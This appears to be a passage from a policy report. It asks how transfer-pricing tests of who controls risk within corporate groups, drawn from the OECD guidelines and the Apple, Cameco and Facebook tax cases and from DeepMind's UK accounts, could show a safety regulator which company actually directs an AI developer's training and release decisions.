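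At step four, the contracts' allocation of the first risk, the risk of failure, does not hold, because the Irish company has the money but made no real decisions. Step five therefore assigns that risk to the parent, which controls it and, we assume, can afford to bear it. Because the Irish staff could not assess the investment even as a lender would, the Irish company would earn no more than a risk-free return on its money, such as the interest on government bonds. At 4%, that is about $84 million a year on $2.1 billion, however well the model sells.

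The contracts also fail for the second risk, and step five is hard to apply to it. The people who control the decision mostly work in London, but the London company, with a profit of $40 million, could not pay a billion-dollar claim. HMRC reasons that capital would move to a company able to control a risk well, which favours allocating the risk to the London company. On a stricter reading, that company lacks the financial capacity, and the parent, which has two votes on the panel and plenty of money, is the more likely candidate.

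The Irish company bears the risk of the weights being stolen, as the contract provides, because it accepted that risk, controls it and can afford the loss. The parent's power to withdraw access does not change this.

If a London member of the release panel moves to San Francisco and signs an employment contract with the parent, control over the risk of a dangerous release moves from Britain to the United States. The same five people still meet by video and look at the same tests, but the parent now employs three of them. The argument about London's money no longer applies, and a regulator who mapped the group a month earlier would now have the wrong country.

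This result assumes that committee members act for their employers. In HMRC's example of a committee majority, the company that employs the majority must be able to direct the committee's decisions. Safety researchers may instead vote as they think right, or follow a chief scientist who works for another company. An inspector would therefore want emails from before the contested votes as well as the list of members.

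### What a safety regulator would have to change

The first difficulty comes at step one, because the OECD defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on the objectives of the business. Harm to strangers therefore counts only if it comes back to the group as fines, claims or lost sales. HMRC treats a risk as significant if the group could not largely remove it without giving up much of its potential profit, so a factory fire does not qualify, because the owner can insure against it. HMRC also thinks a group would not normally have identified a pandemic as a separate risk, since few had controls in place for something so unlikely. An inspector who followed this advice might leave out a small chance that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. A safety regulator would instead have to list risks by the harm they could do to anyone.

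A safety regulator would also have to drop the rule that ends the inquiry at step four, because it needs to know about everyone who can copy the weights or cut off access, including the parent's security team. A tax inspector can stop at the Irish company because only one company needs to bear the theft risk for tax purposes.

The company that bears the loss can be different from the one that controls the risk. If the tax test assigns the dangerous-model risk to the parent because London lacks the money to bear it, the result no longer identifies the three researchers whose votes can stop a release. Who could pay a fine or compensate victims is a sensible but separate question. Bearing the loss on paper also does little to make anyone careful. The Irish company stands to lose most if the model is dangerous, yet none of its staff attends the panel.

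Unused powers are another problem. The parent's chief executive can overrule the panel but never has, and so does not exercise control through that power under the OECD definition. Yet in an emergency, a regulator might well call the chief executive first. Deciding not to intervene is arguably a decision too, but the regulator would need evidence that the chief executive had looked at the test results and chosen to leave them to the panel. A safety version of the test should record both who normally decides and who could step in, as the table does.

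### Committees, informal decisions and software

The tax test works best when a few identifiable people take a decision at a particular moment. It is harder to apply to joint decisions. HMRC regards a committee as among the hardest cases when the contract holder has a substantial minority of its members and it has no consistent rule for reaching agreement. The contract may then prevail, depending on the facts. Maini and Das describe a media group whose head office sets the strategy and total budget while local staff choose the programmes, subject to final approval from the centre. Both matter, and it is hard to say who has the most control. In complicated groups HMRC accepts a rough method, such as counting the decision-makers in each company to help divide the profit. A head count would not help an official who needs a training run stopped immediately. That official needs to know whether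 the run continues if the committee cannot agree, and who may halt it in the meantime.

Informal decisions also make it hard to tell who controls a risk. Maini and Das write that functional analysis of technology companies often finds blurred reporting lines and fairly junior people who pursue opportunities as they see fit. Advisers and tax authorities disagree about how far down the hierarchy to look. Paumier, in *TP aspects of intangibles*, recommends concentrating on strategic posts and the upper part of the layer below, and using job grades and bonuses to find them. HMRC sees no preference in the Guidelines for any level of management. HMRC's approach is better for safety, because a search confined to senior grades might have missed the OpenAI employees who resumed the tests after the attack on Hugging Face.

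Software is the hardest case, because the test assumes that people make the decisions. Stelloh and Madiba note in *Transfer Pricing in the AI Era* that AI systems can do DEMPE work themselves but cannot bear risk. If a model improves itself by further training, an inspector may struggle to say who performed the enhancement, or where. The paper lists three policies under discussion. Tax authorities could treat an AI system as a capital asset and give the profit to its owner or licensee, which is simple but undervalues the companies that trained it. They could treat it as an extension of the workforce and give the profit to whichever company funds, controls or supervises it. Or they could create a new category that treats the system as an economic actor in its own right.

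For a safety regulator, the first policy would lead back to the title holder, which in the example is the Irish company. The third would identify something that cannot receive a legal order. The second is the most useful and fits the OECD's existing rule on outsourcing. Suppose an AI agent manages the $2 billion run overnight, restarting it after faults, dropping bad data and deciding whether to carry on. The parent's executives chose the agent, set its objectives, check its work and can switch it off. By the OECD's reasoning about hired contractors, those executives still control the run. Maini and Das expect AI to concentrate control over risk in this way, among the people who decide whether to invest in it and deploy it.

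This reasoning fails if the executives cannot judge what the agent did. The OECD requires decision-makers to understand the risk and to be able to assess whether the analysis they receive is adequate. If an agent takes 400 decisions a night and a manager approves them all the next morning from a summary the agent wrote, the approval looks much like the board minutes that the OECD disregards. Perhaps no company then controls the risk. The Guidelines treat a similar outcome, in which no company both controls a risk and can afford to bear it, as exceptional, and call for rigorous analysis of how it arose before authorities adjust the transaction. In a safety inquiry, a lack of control would be a serious finding about the run itself and a reason to require a slower process that people could follow.

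Shaw's *Proactive AI governance needed for international tax challenges, experts say* reports on a webcast by the accounting firm Grant Thornton, whose advisers noted that neither American nor OECD guidance directly addresses transactions between AI systems. They advise companies to document who controls AI decision-making. Stelloh and Madiba want records of who selects the models, supplies the training data and monitors performance. An AI regulator could ask for the same records, along with the employer of each person named and the last time that person told the software to stop.

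## Apple in Ireland: head offices with no staff

Under the OECD test, a board that merely signs off on others' decisions does not control a risk. Apple's tax dispute in Ireland concerned a more extreme arrangement, in which two companies attributed most of their profit to "head offices" that had no staff. The European Union's courts took nearly eight years to decide the tax consequences.

### Two companies without a country

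Apple Sales International and Apple Operations Europe were Irish companies that the American parent, Apple Inc., owned through a chain of subsidiaries. They held the rights to use Apple's technology to make and sell products everywhere outside North and South America. Apple Sales International bought finished products from manufacturers and resold them, while Apple Operations Europe made computers in Ireland.

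Each company had a branch in Ireland with hundreds of employees. For tax purposes, the rest of the company was its "head office". According to *Commission Decision (EU) 2017/1283* (2017), the published text of the European Commission's 2016 decision on the case, the head offices had no employees or premises and were not in any country.

Irish law at the time allowed certain companies registered in Ireland to be non-resident for tax if their managers ran them from abroad, even if they weren't resident anywhere else. Ireland accepted that managers in the United States ran these two companies, yet neither had a taxable presence there, and the Commission described them as "stateless" for tax residency. A non-resident company owed Irish tax only on the profit of its Irish branch, so each company's Irish tax bill depended on how it split its profit between the branch and the head office.

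### The rulings of 1991 and 2007

Ireland's tax authority agreed to the split in two tax rulings, letters that confirm in advance how an authority will tax a company. The 1991 ruling set the branch profit of the company that became Apple Sales International at 12.5% of the branch's operating costs. It set the manufacturing company's branch profit at 65% of operating costs up to a limit of between $60 million and $70 million, and 20% of costs above that. The 2007 ruling kept the basic method but changed the percentages. The rest of the companies' profit went to the head offices.

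A profit calculated from costs barely grows when sales rise. If a branch spends $100 million a year and its profit is set at 12.5% of costs, the profit is $12.5 million, and Irish tax, also at 12.5%, is about $1.6 million. The tax is the same whether the company earns $1 billion or $20 billion from its products.

According to Irish officials' notes from 1990, Apple's adviser offered a taxable profit of $30–40 million for the manufacturing company, which had just made $270 million. When asked what the offer was based on, the adviser admitted that there was "no scientific basis for the figure". On 16 May 2007 Apple's adviser proposed the new method, and Ireland accepted it a week later. Neither side explained the percentages in its letter. In both 1990 and 2007, the authority had no study of how the companies ought to divide their profit.

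In 2011 Apple Sales International made a profit of $22.1 billion and declared $9.9 million in tax, or about 0.04%. The following year its profit was about $35 billion, of which it reported €30–40 million to Ireland as taxable trading income.

### The Commission's decision

The Commission learned of the rulings only in May 2013, when a US Senate subcommittee published a report on Apple's taxes. On 30 August 2016 it decided that Ireland had given Apple illegal state aid, a selective advantage granted from public resources that can distort competition. It ordered Ireland to collect up to €13 billion from Apple for the period from June 2003 to September 2014. It was too late to recover aid from earlier years. The European Commission (2016) put Apple's effective tax rate on its European profits at 1% in 2003, falling to 0.005% in 2014, or €50 on each €1 million of profit.

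To reach this result, the Commission treated each branch and its head office as independent firms bargaining with each other. It found that the head offices could not have managed the rights to Apple's technology, because nobody worked there, while the branches did a great deal of work that depended on those rights. An independent firm in the branches' position would not have let an inactive partner take nearly all the profit, so the Commission attributed the rights, and the profit from them, to the branches.

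### The evidence of who did what

The Commission asked for the minutes of every board meeting the two companies had held. Most of the directors were employees of Apple Inc. in the United States, and Apple Sales International paid its directors nothing between 2004 and 2014. Its board met 16 times between January 2009 and September 2011. The directors approved dividends, sometimes of a billion dollars or more, appointed new directors and decided who could operate the bank accounts. Both companies' minutes go back to 1980 but do not mention intellectual property until August 2013, two months after the Commission first wrote to Ireland about tax rulings. Even then, the boards only authorised employees of Apple Inc. to handle its protection.

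Under the cost-sharing agreement, which dated from 1980, the two companies helped to pay for Apple's research in return for their rights. In 2011 Apple Sales International paid $2.2 billion of the $3.9 billion total. The parties amended the agreement 16 times, and directors in Cupertino, California, where Apple has its headquarters, signed several versions. Yet the agreement first appears in the minutes in August 2014, when the board of Apple Sales International agreed to enter into the 2013 version.

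Versions from 2009 and 2013 contain tables that list research, quality control and the hiring and supervision of staff as tasks for both Apple Inc. and the Irish companies. When the Commission asked for examples, Ireland and Apple replied that the tables showed only what each company was authorised to do. Apple had added them to satisfy US Treasury rules. In practice, employees of Apple Inc. did almost all of this work, and Irish staff helped only with testing products and adapting them to local markets. An AI developer's chart of safety responsibilities could mislead an official in the same way.

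Apple argued that the thin minutes did not cover everything the directors did. It told the Commission that management from the United States took place in "myriad ways", but didn't specify them. In court, the companies relied on powers of attorney, which are written authorities to act in a company's name. They argued that people in the United States had used these to negotiate and sign contracts with manufacturers and phone operators for Apple Sales International. They produced three of the four relevant powers late in the first court case and never produced the fourth. They also produced emails about the contracts, but most of these reported on the work of Apple Inc. employees and did not mention Apple Sales International.

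The Irish branches did real work. Apple Sales International's branch, which had the equivalent of 1,660 full-time staff in September 2011, bought and sold products, organised deliveries and ran customer support. It also managed everyday risks such as unsold stock and customers who did not pay. The other branch made iMacs and MacBooks and developed its own manufacturing methods. But executives in Cupertino decided which products Apple would develop and when it would launch them.

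### Why the two courts disagreed

In July 2020 the General Court of the European Union (2020), which heard the case first, annulled the Commission's decision for lack of proof that Apple had received an advantage. It held that the Commission had argued by exclusion, inferring that the branches must have managed the rights because nobody worked at the head offices. The court held that an authority has to show what the branches actually did. It regarded their work as mostly support for strategies set in the United States, which was not enough to justify attributing all the profit to them. It also did not accept that the absence of decisions from the minutes proved anything, since the directors could have taken decisions without recording them.

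The objection to arguing by exclusion seems logically sound. If an AI developer's release committee in Dublin has no staff, it doesn't follow that the lawyers in the same office approve the releases. On appeal, the Commission accepted that a lack of staff was not enough under Irish law, but denied that it had relied on that alone. In *Commission v Ireland* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union agreed that the Commission had based its conclusion on two findings, that the head offices did nothing with the rights and that the branches did a lot.

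The Court of Justice also found that the General Court had made the wrong comparison. Under the General Court's own reading of Irish law, it should have compared each branch with the other parts of the same company, but it compared the branches with Apple Inc., a separate company, and so found their contribution small. The Court of Justice also excluded the late powers of attorney and the emails because the companies had not given them to the Commission during its investigation.

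The point about the minutes matters most to other regulators. If a decision's absence from the minutes could not count as evidence, the Commission would have had to prove that no decision had ever been made anywhere, which is close to impossible. The Court of Justice held that this was too heavy a burden. An authority that has read all the minutes can therefore treat the absence of decisions as evidence that none were made, and the company can respond by producing records of them.

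The Court of Justice gave final judgment itself on 10 September 2024 instead of sending the case back. The money was in a blocked account, which held almost €13.8 billion at the end of 2023 (The Irish Times, *EU top court ruling paves way for Apple to pay Ireland*, 2024). With interest, Ireland was to recover about €14.1 billion (Anderson, Baeten and colleagues, *Your Homework Will Be Graded*, 2024).

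The judgment came more than 33 years after the first ruling and 11 years after the Commission's first letter. The rulings had expired in 2014, and Apple had since reorganised its Irish companies. Even if a safety regulator took only three years, as the Commission did between its first letter and its decision, it would probably be investigating a model that the developer had already replaced.

### The comparison that left out California

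Quality control shows how much the result depended on which entities the court compared. The two companies told the General Court that thousands of people worldwide worked on it, only one of them in Ireland. That one employee is negligible compared with Apple's worldwide staff, but the head offices had no staff, so a comparison between branch and head office favours the branch.

The Court of Justice held that each company's Irish branch had a better claim to the profit than its head office. It did not hold that people in Cork directed Apple's technology. Ireland wanted to look at the branch alone, which would have left most of the profit outside Ireland, while the Commission wanted to compare the branch with the head office. Nobody in the case argued that Irish law required counting the work of Apple Inc., the parent. The Court added that Apple Inc. was left out because the group had chosen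 to transfer the costs and risks of its technology to the two companies by contract.

This makes more sense in tax than it might seem, because dividing one company's profit between its parts is only one of two calculations. The other sets the transfer price that the company pays its parent, and the American tax authority could argue that this price was too low if Apple Inc. did most of the valuable work. The OECD's six-step test, which compares separate companies, would have included Apple Inc. from the start.

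A safety inquiry has no second calculation to correct a mistake in the first. The judgment is only about tax, so applying it to AI is an analogy. Suppose an Irish company is the provider of a model in the EU. Its board meets twice a year. Its Dublin office has 40 staff, who write the technical documents, test the model in European languages and answer letters from officials. A committee of the parent's employees in San Francisco decides on every release. If an official asks only whether the Irish board or the Dublin office does the safety sign-off, the evidence will point to the Dublin office, because its staff know the model. But ordering the head of that office to stop a release would have no effect until someone in San Francisco agreed to obey.

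A regulator that only compares two candidates will always pick one, even when neither makes the decision. It should therefore allow "neither" as an answer and consider every company in the group from the start, along with outside contractors. Whether it has legal power over the company it identifies is a separate question and shouldn't limit whom it examines.

### Objections to the judgment

Critics say the Court of Justice got Irish law wrong. According to *The CJEU draws a line under the Apple State aid saga*, a note by the Irish law firm Arthur Cox, Irish case law attributes value to a branch based only on what the branch does, without comparing it with the head office. On that view, Ireland could tax only a fair return on the distribution and assembly done by the staff in Cork.

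The Court of Justice replied that if only the holder of the rights counted, the profit from them would always go to the head office. A non-resident company's head office is by definition abroad, so Ireland could never tax that profit. This is a good answer to Apple's argument that a branch must control the rights before it can earn anything from them, but a weaker answer to Arthur Cox, because an authority that looks only at the branch can still tax a fair price for the branch's own work.

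Procedure also affected the outcome. The General Court had already accepted that comparing the branch with the head office was the correct reading of Irish law, and neither Ireland nor Apple's companies cross-appealed on that point. 39 Essex Chambers (2025), a group of London barristers, note that the General Court's findings on national law are in principle final. They consider it "unwise to be too sure" even of the basic facts, because the case blurred the line between fact and law.

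Ireland also complained that the Commission had used 2010 OECD guidance on branches to judge tax rulings from 1991 and 2007. The Court of Justice answered that the ban on state aid had applied to Ireland since it joined the European Communities in 1973, and that the Commission had used the guidance only as a helpful reference. The Belgian law firm Eubelius, in *The Apple judgment* (2024), reads the outcome narrowly. In its view, member states remain free to define taxable income, and Ireland lost because it had misapplied its own law. If that is right, the judgment does not set a general rule that profit, let alone responsibility, belongs wherever the staff are. The part about what the minutes left out is easier to apply elsewhere, because it concerns proof rather than Irish tax.

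### How to detect an empty decision-maker

An AI developer could have an arrangement similar to Apple's head offices. Its Irish subsidiary might have a model approval committee with a charter, five members and minutes that always end "the committee approved the release". Those minutes would look much the same whether the committee made the decision or only recorded what executives in California had already settled.

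The regulator should therefore ask for all the minutes over several years, rather than a sample the company chooses, and look for the first mention of each model, training budget and decision to copy the weights. Minutes written before the inquiry began are better evidence, because a company will write fuller ones once it knows officials are reading them. The regulator should then compare the dates with records the committee doesn't write, such as logs of when a training run started or when customers first got access. If a model was available on Tuesday and the committee approved its release on Thursday, the committee did not make the decision. The approval in August 2014 of a 2013 agreement is a mismatch of this kind.

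For every task in the company's chart of responsibilities, the regulator should request one example with a name and a date. The Commission did this with Apple's tables and was told that the tables described permissions. For a safety committee, the most useful example is a model that it delayed or sent back for more tests. A committee that has never changed anything may have seen only good models, so the regulator should also ask what information the members received, how long they had to read it and what questions they asked.

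The members' employment contracts would show who pays them and who can dismiss them. If a member acts under a delegated power, the company should supply the document that delegates it and an example of the member using it, such as an email written on the subsidiary's behalf. The regulator should set a deadline for these records and warn that it will treat missing ones as evidence that the committee did not decide.

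Once a regulator has proved that the committee only approves decisions someone else has made, it still has to identify that person. To do so, it needs the earliest draft of the paper the committee approved, the name and employer of its author, and the messages in which somebody told the author what to recommend.

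## Cameco and Facebook: disputes in which the contracts held

Apple's two Irish companies lost their case because their head offices did nothing with the rights they held. Courts in other countries have let a subsidiary keep what its contracts gave it, even though the parent's staff had done the negotiating or the engineering. Two of the largest such disputes involved Cameco, a Canadian uranium producer, and Facebook, now called Meta. In both, the tax agency argued that the foreign subsidiary had contributed little, but the judges held that the tax rules did not allow them to set its contracts aside for that reason.

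### Cameco's Russian uranium

In 1993 the United States and Russia agreed on how Russia could sell uranium from its nuclear arsenal. *Her Majesty the Queen v. Cameco Corporation* (Webb, 2020), the judgment of Canada's Federal Court of Appeal, recounts how Cameco first tried to buy this uranium on its own and later led the negotiations for a group of Western companies. When the contract was ready in 1999, Cameco had its Luxembourg subsidiary sign it. The subsidiary, which did business through a Swiss branch, also agreed to buy Russian uranium from Urenco, an enrichment company. In 2002 the subsidiary transferred its business to a Swiss sister company, which also bought the uranium Cameco mined, apparently except for what Cameco sold to Canadian customers.

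Uranium was cheap in 1999, but its price rose steeply after 2002, and the Swiss company made large profits by reselling it. Cameco itself lost money in 2005 and 2006, partly because a flood at one of its mines forced it to buy uranium from its subsidiary. Canada's tax agency added C$43 million to Cameco's income for 2003, C$197 million for 2005 and C$243 million for 2006, a total of about C$483 million. It also reassessed 2007 to 2013. Mining Journal reported in 2020 that the government was holding C$303 million of Cameco's cash and C$482 million in letters of credit.

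According to the tax lawyer Boidman, the government argued at trial that the Swiss company was a facade and the whole arrangement a sham. A sham, in this legal sense, is a set of documents meant to make outsiders believe in rights and duties that the parties have not really created. On appeal the government dropped the sham accusation and argued that the Swiss company added nothing of value. It could point out that Cameco, the parent, had found the opportunity, led the talks and guaranteed the Swiss company's obligations under both purchase contracts in return for a fee.

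### Why the Swiss company kept the profit

The Tax Court of Canada ruled for Cameco in September 2018. It found no evidence that the contracts misstated the parties' intentions, according to EY's *Tax Court of Canada finds for the taxpayer* (2018). The subsidiary at first had only options to buy the uranium, but from 2001 the Western companies were bound to take a certain amount. The judge held that the subsidiary was entitled to the gain when the price rose because it had accepted the risk that the price would fall. Cameco's guarantee weakens this argument a little, since Cameco would have had to pay if the subsidiary could not, but the judge took it into account.

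The judge also asked what Cameco had given up by letting its subsidiary sign. In March 1999 the Russian contract was worth almost nothing, and without the options it would have had a negative value. Nobody knew that the uranium price would soar. A parent can hand over an opportunity that has no value without being paid for it, as an independent company might have done. The judge also found that Cameco had sold its own uranium to the subsidiary at prices within the normal market range.

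Canadian law at the time let the tax agency correct the terms of a transaction inside a group to those that independent companies would have agreed. The agency could also replace the whole transaction with a different one, but only if independent companies would not have made the original at all and its main purpose was to save tax. In an example from the OECD's 1995 guidelines, a company sells another company in its group, for one lump sum, all the intellectual property that its future research will ever produce. A tax authority might reasonably treat that sale as a continuing research agreement instead.

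Cameco was the first Tax Court case on the power to replace transactions, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Tax Court of Canada rejects Minister's upward adjustments*. Law Times' digest of the ruling, *Finding that principal purpose was to save tax was not condemnation*, shows that the judge accepted that the two Russian uranium deals were set up mainly to save tax. The government still lost because it could not meet the other condition for replacing them.

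On appeal, the government said that Cameco would never have given such an opportunity to an independent company, so the agency could move all the subsidiary's profit to Canada. The Federal Court of Appeal held that the test was whether any independent parties would have made such a deal, on any terms. A French state company and an American trader had signed the same contract with the Russians, so independent parties would have. The government's reading would also have applied to every Canadian company that expanded abroad through its own subsidiary, since a company that wants to run a foreign business does not sell an independent company the right to run it.

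Webb found another problem with the remedy: the law allowed the agency to replace one transaction with another, but the government wanted to replace it with nothing, as if the Swiss company did not exist. Even without the Swiss company, the profit would not obviously have gone to Canada. The uranium came from and was sold outside Canada, so Cameco's American sales company could have bought it directly.

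The government did not challenge any of the trial judge's findings of fact, so the appeal settled only what the law meant. In February 2021, the Supreme Court of Canada refused to hear a further appeal in *Her Majesty the Queen v. Cameco Corporation*.

The OECD's six-step test might have produced a different answer. An inspector using it would have asked whose staff decided to commit the group to Russian uranium, and whether anyone in Switzerland could judge the risk. If the decision was made in Canada, the parent controlled the price risk, and the gain from the later rise in price would have belonged to the parent, whatever the contract was worth in 1999. The Canadian judges did not have to decide this. Suarez (2018), a tax lawyer who welcomed the trial ruling, noted that Canadian precedent differs from the OECD's approach. He also praised the judge for looking at what the parties actually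 did. That praise is fair, since the judge checked that the subsidiary had bought and sold uranium as the contracts provided, but he did not have to ask whose idea each purchase was.

### Canada changes its rule

An alert on Mondaq, a website that republishes law firms' articles, traces the reform of Canada's transfer pricing rule back to this defeat. The government put the reform in its November 2025 budget, and it became law on 26 March 2026, according to BLG's *Bill C-15 receives royal assent* (2026). It applies to tax years that began after 4 November 2025, so companies that use the calendar year are covered from 2026. The courts have not had time to interpret it.

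Under the new rule, an official starts with the contract and then works out the actual conditions of the transaction, according to PwC's *Tax Insights* (2025). The reform also aligns the law with the OECD guidelines and abolishes the old power to replace transactions, along with the condition that defeated the government in Cameco's case. Advisers disagree about how new this is. BLG thinks the concepts are mostly familiar and the important change is to the legal framework around them. International Tax Review's *Canada's elimination of the TP nonrecognition and replacement rule* (2026) calls the reform the most significant since the regime began in 1997 and predicts a materially greater risk that the agency will treat a transaction differently from how the contract describes it.

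The new rule applies to existing structures, but only for future tax years. A group with an arrangement like Cameco's could therefore keep its past profits in Switzerland but have to defend the same contracts under a different test in future years. Lexpert's *Budget 2025 and the end of form-over-substance* reports that the government expects the rule to raise C$510 million over five years.

### How Facebook's technology came to have two owners

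Facebook's dispute is closer to the AI problem because it concerned software that the group's engineers were continually rewriting. American tax rules let companies in a group sign a cost-sharing arrangement, in which each company pays for part of a technology's development in proportion to the benefit it expects and owns the results in its own territory. If a group spends $1 billion on development and its Irish company expects 44% of the benefit, the Irish company pays $440 million and can then use the results in its territory without paying a royalty, even if it employs no engineers. It must also pay for the technology that already exists when it joins, because the new work builds on that technology.

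Facebook made such an arrangement in September 2010. The details come from the US Tax Court's *Facebook, Inc. & Subsidiaries v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2025). The American parent received a perpetual and exclusive right to exploit the technology in the United States and Canada. The Irish side received the same right for the rest of the world, where about 384 million of Facebook's more than 500 million monthly users lived.

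The Irish side consisted of two companies. One was a holding company with no employees, whose stated place of management was the Cayman Islands. The other had 171 staff in Dublin, most of whom supported users, sold advertising or helped advertisers. The court's list of their departments does not include engineering, while Facebook as a whole had 574 engineers. The parent had put about $34 million of capital into the holding company. For 2010 the Irish side owed the parent about $100 million for the existing technology, users and brand. It paid $5 million in cash and the rest with an IOU.

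A user in France therefore had an agreement with an Irish company. That company lawfully owned the French rights to the software, which the American parent had contributed and whose later versions Facebook's engineers would write. A Canadian user had an agreement with the parent, although the site was mostly the same product everywhere.

### What the American tax agency disputed

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) contested the price but not the structure. It accepted that the Irish side had validly agreed to share the costs and risks, and it did not argue that any of the companies or transactions lacked economic substance.

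Facebook had valued the Irish side's entry payment for existing assets at $6.3 billion. The IRS put it at $13.88 billion in 2016 and at $19.945 billion after the trial. It also argued that the Irish side should have paid 53.5% of the annual development costs, rather than the 44% Facebook had used.

In May 2025 the court largely accepted the IRS's method and upheld the regulations behind it, but it rejected several of the numbers. The IRS had relied on a forecast of $10 billion in revenue for 2013. Facebook's finance team had forecast only about $8.1 billion, and the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told the team to add $1.9 billion from products that nobody had yet thought of. The court removed the $1.9 billion. It also raised the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which a valuer marks down future income for delay and risk, from 14.44% to 17.7%. At the higher rate, $1 billion expected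 in ten years is worth about $196 million today instead of $260 million.

The third correction raised what the Irish side should earn for selling advertising. The IRS had allowed the Irish side its costs plus 8%, the rate Facebook paid its foreign sales offices. But Facebook guaranteed those offices against loss, while the Irish side bore the risk of weak sales under the new contracts. The court allowed costs plus 13.9%, a figure based on independent advertising and marketing firms.

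With these changes, the IRS's own model gave an entry payment of about $7.8 billion, some $1.5 billion more than Facebook's figure and $12 billion less than the agency's. The court accepted the IRS's method for sharing annual costs and left the final calculation to the parties. Bloomberg Government's *Facebook Mostly Loses on Intangibles Valuation in Tax Court* reports that the IRS had originally assessed only $1.73 million in tax for 2010. Facebook had warned investors that the bill could reach $9 billion if the IRS's position applied to later years, and a second case, covering 2011 and 2013, was still open.

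The IRS came closest to the OECD's approach when it argued that the Irish side had too little capital to bear serious risk. The court replied that this argument would make any cost-sharing arrangement between a parent and a new subsidiary pointless. Under the regulations, the test was what the subsidiary had promised to do from then on, so its earlier inability to bear the risk was irrelevant. The OECD test would also have required the Irish side to control the risks of development, which looks unlikely because it had no engineering department.

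The American rules do limit the subsidiary's profit through the entry payment. This payment is meant to leave the subsidiary with a return that matches the risk on its investment, plus a market rate for its sales work. The parent gets any further profit that the group expected at the outset. An American judge can therefore accept that a subsidiary owns half the world's rights and still give it little credit for the engineers' work. If the business does better than forecast, though, the subsidiary may keep the extra profit unless that profit is large enough to let the IRS reopen the price.

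The court did not accept every document. In February 2010 Facebook bought Octazen, a Malaysian company whose software copied people's contacts from their email accounts. Facebook argued that the Irish side owned this software by September, which would have strengthened its case for a different valuation method. The agreements transferring it to Ireland were dated March, but the companies did not sign them until December. The parent had recorded the purchase in its own accounts, and the court found no other evidence of an earlier transfer, so it held that the parent still owned the software in September.

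### Two owners of one model

A frontier developer could sign the same kind of arrangement. Suppose a Californian parent and its Irish subsidiary share the cost of training a model. The parent owns the rights in the United States and Canada, and the subsidiary owns them everywhere else. One team in San Francisco trains the model, producing one set of weights. This example and the conclusions drawn from it are this report's own analysis.

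A regulator that asked who owns the model would get two correct answers, and neither would identify who ordered the training run. The laws described earlier could also apply to different companies. The Irish subsidiary is arguably the provider in the EU, because it paid for part of the work and sells the model there. It probably isn't a frontier developer under California's law, unless the run could not start without its approval.

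The division by territory also works much better for profits than for files. If a European authority ordered the Irish owner to delete the weights, the American parent would still have an identical copy and a lawful right to use it. Only the agreement between the two companies would stop the parent from using that copy to serve European customers, and the parent could amend the agreement whenever it liked.

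### Contract or conduct

If a safety law uses a word like "develop" without saying whose decisions count, judges have to choose between relying on a group's contracts and relying on its conduct. Webb rejected the Canadian government's reading partly because Parliament could easily have written the law that way, and he drafted the words it would have needed. He noted that Canadian tax law is explicit when it lets officials look through a company to its owners. A legislature that wants an AI regulator to look past a group's contracts should say so in the statute.

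There are good reasons to respect contracts. A company needs to know its duties before it acts, but the Canadian government was in effect judging a 1999 deal by 2006 uranium prices. Similarly, an AI subsidiary could carry out its written duties and learn years later that a regulator had reassigned them after reading the parent's emails. The companies are also legally separate. A shareholder generally does not own its company's assets, and the Swiss company owed its suppliers money in its own name. Its creditors relied on knowing which company they were dealing with.

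But a rule based on conduct can be just as clear if the legislature writes it in advance. Canada's reform gives companies that kind of notice because it changes the test only for future years. A conduct rule also does not have to deny that the subsidiary exists. The parent is a legal person too, and a law can make it responsible for its own employees' decisions. The Canadian government lost to Cameco because it wanted to treat the subsidiary's purchases as the parent's. A safety regulator that finds the parent's executives ordering a training run does not need to attribute the subsidiary's actions to the parent.

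Contracts inside a group are also weaker evidence than contracts with outsiders. The Russian seller bargained for its own interests, so its contract with Cameco's subsidiary is some evidence of what both sides really agreed. When a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary agree on who is responsible for safety, neither has much reason to object if the agreement is untrue. The American court looked for outside evidence when Facebook relied on the backdated transfer, and a safety regulator has at least as much reason to do so.

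A conduct rule is slow to apply, as in Apple's case, and this is its main drawback. The Tax Court of Canada sat for 69 days and heard 27 witnesses before it decided who was entitled to three years of profit. A sensible law might therefore look at both the contract and conduct. It could hold the company named in the contract responsible from the first day and require it to obey orders at once. It could also hold responsible any other company in the group whose employees decide to start, continue or stop the training, whatever the contract says. The group would then gain nothing by naming a subsidiary with no power over the run, since the parent would answer for the decision as well.

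## Google DeepMind: research in London, a parent in California

The judges in the Cameco and Facebook cases could read the contracts between the companies, but public documents give much less information about who runs Google's AI development. "Google DeepMind", the name on the Gemini models, is a business unit of Google, not a company. The registered company closest to it is DeepMind Technologies Limited. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014 for around $650 million. Companies House's *Company Overview for DeepMind Technologies Limited* lists an office in London and describes its business as research. As a British company, it has to publish accounts.

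### A research company without researchers

DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 describes a company that does research and development for other companies in the group headed by Alphabet, Google's parent. Those companies paid it £1,325 million in 2024, down from £1,527 million in 2023.

The company has no staff of its own. Its workforce is "directly employed by other Alphabet group companies", which are not named in the accounts. They charged DeepMind £1,012 million that year for staff and related costs. The hypothetical London company in the OECD example employed its own researchers, but a researcher in the Alphabet group can work in London, on projects that a London company sells, under a contract with another Alphabet company.

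DeepMind Technologies owns almost nothing that could train a model. At the end of 2024 its equipment was worth £176,000, all of it furniture and fittings. Its non-staff costs fell from about £564 million in 2023 to £102 million in 2024. The directors attribute the fall in total costs to lower charges from group companies. They do not say what those charges covered, but computing is one possibility. According to the British government's *Published reports* (2026), the company paid suppliers' invoices worth only about £15 million in the first half of 2026.

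The company has two directors, Kenneth Yi and Valentine Bohan. CorpSignals' *Deepmind Technologies Limited*, a copy of company-register data, lists one as living in Ireland and the other in the United States. Neither Hassabis nor Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs the lab, was on the board when it approved the accounts in July 2025. In DeepMind's *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act*, the directors say they delegate operating decisions to management. Management reports on research collaborations and compliance to the Alphabet board, and the company's directors also receive that information.

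The clearest sign that the lab and the company are different things comes from 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its US research group. In a memo to staff, Google put Jeff Dean, a co-founder of Brain, in charge of its most important AI projects, beginning with a series of powerful models. The merger was the biggest reorganisation of Google's AI work in a decade, but the London company's directors wrote that it had "no impact on the operations of the company".

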